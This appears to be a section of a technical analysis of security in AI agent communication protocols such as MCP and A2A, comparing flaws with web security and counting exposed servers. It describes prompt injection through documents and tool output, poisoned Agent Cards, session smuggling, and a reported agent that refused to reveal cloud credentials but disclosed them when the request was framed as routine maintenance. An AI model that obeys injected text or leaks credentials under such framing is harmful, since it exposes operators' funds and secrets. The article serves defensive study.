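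A reasonable compromise is to end encryption at each company's border. The manufacturer's gateway inspects an outgoing order, encrypts it for the supplier's gateway, and sends it through relays that cannot read it. With SLIM, the gateways could be the members of the MLS group. The gateways remain valuable targets and need the precautions that LiteLLM's users learned about in April. Alternatively, each agent's machine can inspect messages after decrypting them, as in Rajagopalan and Rao's design. No central gateway then holds readable messages, but an intruder who controls the machine may be able to disable the inspection.

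The payment request doesn't need a gateway that reads it, because the payments server already checks the bill, payee and amount against the record the employee approved. The request can therefore stay encrypted all the way from the invoice agent to that server. Inspection is more useful for web searches and other calls that bring in text from strangers, and these calls usually contain less that could be stolen at a relay.

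## How the problem differs from web application security

OWASP, the nonprofit behind the best-known list of web vulnerabilities, published a separate top ten for agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) wrote that "the nature of security changed forever" once AI began taking actions. The list's seventh category, ASI07, is Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as messages between agents that lack authentication or protection, which allows spoofing. Snyk's training lesson *Insecure Inter-Agent Communication* lists the missing controls as authentication, authorisation, encryption and integrity checks.

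Web engineers have worked with all four for decades. OWASP has other categories for risks that depend on a model, such as malicious content that changes an agent's goal. Its list therefore doesn't settle whether communication between agents is a new security problem or a familiar one with more serious consequences.

### What a valid credential reveals about intent

An operator can read the code of a payroll script or a web page and predict the requests it will send. An agent's requests are harder to predict because they depend on what it has read. An agent that pays invoices might send a correct payment in the morning and a fraudulent one in the afternoon, with the same token, because it has since read a delivery note with false bank details.

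Even in web applications, a valid credential doesn't prove intent. A user can log in correctly and then pay a forged invoice. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes a user's browser send a request the user never chose. For this reason, banks check payees and amounts as well as passwords.

The main difference is that developers can fix the weakness less reliably in agents than in web applications. A correct check stops forged browser requests every time, whereas a model may refuse a harmful request in one form and accept it in another. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes an agent that refused to show its cloud credentials but returned them when the researchers presented the same action as routine maintenance. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar distinction between SQL injection, which targets a parser with fixed rules, and prompt injection,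 which targets a probabilistic model. The payments server needs the same check of bill, payee and amount that would catch a deceived employee, but will probably need it more often.

### Missing browser protections

The invoice agent's calls to the payments server have no protection like the same-origin policy. Ordinary microservices lack it too, but they mostly don't need it, because they don't run scripts from strangers' sites and they attach a token only to the requests their developers specified.

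The argument is stronger when the agent operates a browser, because the agent may open hundreds of pages a day that no person chose, on a machine with local services. AutoJack began with such a page, but the page could probably have carried out the same attack from the developer's own browser, and the attacks on OpenClaw needed no browsing agent at all. An agent's browser seems to give attackers more opportunities to exploit an old kind of flaw.

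### Authority that passes through several parties

An A2A task can pass through several agents, and Zheng and Zhang point out that none of the protocols they studied prevents an agent from passing on more authority than it received.

Conventional services also delegate, often through OAuth. A travel site may call an airline, a hotel and a card processor for a single booking. Its developers normally choose those partners in advance, whereas an agent can choose one in the middle of a job. In practice the agent's choice is limited, because companies usually have to agree on certificates and authorisation servers first.

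In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for OAuth flaws in 119 working MCP servers and confirmed 325, with at least one on every server. The flaws were of nine types, none of which depends on an AI model. The most common, on 114 servers, was a registration endpoint that let an anonymous client choose any address to receive authorisation codes. Eighty-one servers used a second OAuth login to reach another company's service for the user, and flaws specific to that step affected 18 servers, fewer than any other category.

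Ordinary OAuth has a poor record too. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, in which 97 of 100 login providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attacks that remove or weaken PKCE protection (PKCE downgrades) succeeded against 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% for the MCP servers. Some of the gap may be real, but the two studies used different tests. The MCP servers were also an unusual group, because Zhou and colleagues could test only those that let clients register automatically. Fewer than half of the 2,428 OAuth servers they found advertised that feature.

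### Instructions inside the data

A stock-control program that receives the status "shipped" compares the word with a list of known values, but text that the invoice agent receives from a tool or another agent becomes part of the prompt its model uses to choose the next action. A stream can therefore deliver new instructions to the agent throughout a job, in the same messages as the results.

Attackers have long exploited programs that confuse data with instructions. SQL injection and cross-site scripting work this way, as did the attack on LeRobot. Developers can prevent each of these attacks by keeping data and instructions separate, for example by passing a caller's text to a database separately from the query. Language models have no equivalent fix. A developer can label untrusted text and train a model to ignore instructions in it, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't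 guarantee that the next one will fail.

This is the best reason to treat agent security as a distinct problem. It concerns what happens after a message arrives, so no change to the channel will solve it.

### Would the flaws exist without a model?

Many published attacks on agent software don't depend on what the model reads. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, describes two critical flaws in Langflow, a program for building agents, that IBM disclosed on 28 October 2026. One gave any caller an administrator's session through an automatic login that was on by default. Earlier fixes had shortened the life of the resulting tokens, but Langflow kept issuing them to anonymous callers. The other flaw allowed code injection, also without an account. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that a single researcher found server-side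 request forgery in MCP servers from Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city.

The 15 flaws below are not a random sample, so their proportions don't show how common each kind is. The last column indicates whether the same software would have the same flaw if it did a similar job without a model.

| Flaw | Channel | Weakness | Would it exist with no model? |
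|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI's API server, with its login check turned off | HTTP | Missing authentication | Yes |
| Ruflo's terminal tool, open to strangers | HTTP | Missing authentication | Yes |
| Langflow's automatic administrator login | HTTP | Improper authentication | Yes |
| Unchecked metadata addresses in MCP software kits | HTTP | Server-side request forgery | Yes |
| LiteLLM's check of virtual keys | HTTP | SQL injection | Yes |
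| MCP libraries open to DNS rebinding | HTTP on loopback | Missing `Host` check | Yes |
| gRPC-Go's path without a slash (CVE-2026-33186) | gRPC | Inconsistent parsing | Yes |
| LeRobot's pickles from strangers | gRPC | Unsafe decoding, missing authentication | Yes |
| OpenClaw's leaked token | WebSocket | Unchecked gateway address, missing `Origin` check | Yes |
| AutoJack's command in a URL | WebSocket | Missing authentication | Yes, if a person's browser loads the page |
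| Claude Code's editor extensions | WebSocket | Missing authentication and `Origin` check | Yes |
| A2A streams that outlive a client's permission | SSE or gRPC | Missing repeat check | Yes |
| A2A contexts with no owner, found with A2ABreak | Any A2A binding | Missing ownership check | In part: a stranger could join the conversation, but the model reveals its contents |
| Poisoned text in Agent Cards | HTTP | Prompt injection | No |
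| Agent session smuggling | A2A | Prompt injection | No |

Twelve of the 15 flaws would exist without a model, which supports the view that the problem is familiar. But published records probably understate the model's role. Vulnerability records usually name a product and its affected versions, but often no version fixes a prompt injection, so many cases are never recorded. An operator who had patched those 12 flaws could still lose money because of the false bank details in the delivery note.

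*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger count, based on automated tests of 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. Padilla regards two categories of weakness as unique to systems in which a model reads the text: poisoned tool descriptions, which affected 47 servers, and prompt injection through tool output, which affected 22. Authentication weaknesses affected 380 servers, command injection 38 and server-side request forgery 29. The two categories that need a model made up 69 of the 655 findings, or about one in ten. Without the authentication findings, they made up a quarter. The counts are rough, because the tests rely on indirect signs and one server can appear in several categories.

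However, Padilla's account of what is new is too broad. The paper lists path traversal through MCP's page cursors among attacks with no direct counterpart in web security. Path traversal is an old attack in which a caller puts a file location where the program expects something else, and only the field it uses here is new.

### Comparing agent protocols

Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, compared three protocols on 14 possible weaknesses. In CORAL, agents exchange messages through a central server and can pay each other over a blockchain. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) is a REST-based standard whose developers had announced a merger with A2A, the third protocol. Each protocol's exposure score is the number of confirmed weaknesses plus half the number of partial ones:

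| Protocol | How the researchers judged it | Confirmed | Partial | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | From published papers, largely their own earlier one | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| ACP | Attacks on their own simulation, with signature checks deliberately loosened | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| CORAL | Attacks on the official server | 5 | 4 | 7 |

The scores do not support a ranking. The researchers attacked real software only for CORAL, and nobody tested A2A. The 14 weaknesses also include consent fatigue and gaps in regulatory compliance, which depend heavily on the product built with the protocol. CORAL's score does not match the detailed results, which list four confirmed weaknesses and seven that the researchers considered only in theory.

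The attacks on CORAL's server are more informative. Louck and colleagues ran nine attacks in each of 50 trials. Every time, the server accepted a connection with an invalid key and another from an agent that did not belong to the session. It also let one client open 20 sessions and 20 connections without hitting a limit. But it rejected every forged or replayed message and kept data from leaking between sessions. The failures were missing authentication, authorisation and rate limits, which an ordinary web security test would look for. The researchers did not test prompt injection on CORAL, so the experiment provides little evidence about risks that depend on a model.

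Zheng and Zhang instead tested agent protocols against 11 security principles. Their tool, AgentConform, works in two stages:

1. It turns the written rules of a protocol into a formal model. For MCP, the researchers extracted 37 rules from eight documents. A checker then explores every state that a small version of the model can reach, and records the steps that lead to any violation.
2. It repeats those steps against working software, to find out whether the violation also occurs there.

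The first stage found 33 violations across MCP, A2A and three less common protocols. In the second, Zheng and Zhang ran 42 tests on official software for two protocols and report confirming violations. They are withholding the full results until vendors have had time to respond.

Some of the 33 violations occur because a protocol's software doesn't meet the protocol's own requirements. For example, MCP requires servers to sanitise tool output, but Zheng and Zhang found that its reference software kit did not. Others occur because a protocol lacks a rule that the researchers consider necessary. A2A, for example, sets no limits on delegation. Of the 11 principles, only prompt integrity, which forbids outside text from changing an agent's instructions, clearly requires a model. Others, such as verified identities, audit records and credentials that stop working when a session closes, also apply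 to ordinary software such as payroll systems.

Zheng and Zhang's more original finding is that 20 of 21 safety properties failed in their models of five protocol combinations. Suppose a purchasing agent reads a supplier's document through an MCP tool and then delegates work through A2A. An instruction hidden in the document could make the agent delegate more authority than the employee gave it. A request that needs the user's consent under one protocol might also go through another protocol that has no consent step.

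That result is less surprising than it sounds, because none of the protocols sets security rules for the program that connects them. A conventional gateway between two business systems can also forward too much authority, but with agents, a sentence in a document can now cause this. The models contained only two or three agents, which is enough to demonstrate a failure but not to prove that a larger system is safe.

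### How many servers are exposed

If most of the known flaws are ordinary ones, the number of servers without ordinary protections matters a great deal. According to Wiz, an open MCP server differs from an unprotected REST endpoint because every MCP server can list its tools and their parameters in a standard form, so one scanner can communicate with all of them. Published API descriptions and gRPC reflection give attackers similar help, but no single format covers every service. Wiz also found servers that put a model with shell access behind a tool, where the machine's only protection is that the model may refuse harmful requests.

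The newest figure is in Aleinikov's *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, a blog post of 2 December 2026 that relays data from the AllMCPs directory. Earlier counts include an internet-wide scan in Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* and a smaller one in Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*.

| Source | Date | MCP servers found | Access without a credential |
|---|---|---|---|
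| Goldberg | Undated | 1,862 | All 119 checked by hand listed their tools |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | 11,379 listed at least one tool |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 41% had no authentication |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 | 106 of 464 in the one scan that counted them |
| Aleinikov | December 2026 | 8,774 | 53% had no authentication |

These totals do not show how fast the number of servers grew, because each project searched differently. Censys had been scanning for only four days when it made its count, and eight days later it had over 21,000 servers in its data. Servers also appear and disappear quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. None of the projects counted A2A agents or servers that run only on a user's own machine.

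Padilla's most prominent figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but some of those servers used API keys or fixed tokens instead. Padilla also excluded servers that answered the first request with an authentication error, so the tested group had proportionally fewer well-protected servers than the internet as a whole. The shares from Zhou and colleagues and from Aleinikov, between two-fifths and just over half, are probably better estimates for servers that anyone can reach.

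A server with no authentication may be harmless. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave strangers access to over 5,000 customer records. According to Wiz, about 70% of exposed servers listed all their tools to an anonymous caller, 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool, and 10% exposed a sensitive system. Censys found about 90 servers listing tools with names such as `run_command`, but did not call the tools. Censys also found what looked like a company's production settings on 18 machines, but concluded they were most likely a decoy for attackers.

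Scan results can depend on the scanner. Wiz reports that nearly all the servers it found still used MCP's original 2024 version, which had no authentication, while Censys found that version on only 8%. A server that supports several of the early versions normally accepts whichever one the client proposes, so the difference may come from the scanners' settings. Automated risk scores also vary widely. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July study in which existing scanners called 96.89% of servers risky, a signal the study judged unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

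A directory listing doesn't show that an MCP server has been vetted. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company Ox found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed servers, some of which had expired domains. Someone who registers an expired domain could receive the calls that agents still send there. A company can learn more by testing the servers it runs or relies on, starting with a harmless tool call that carries no credential.
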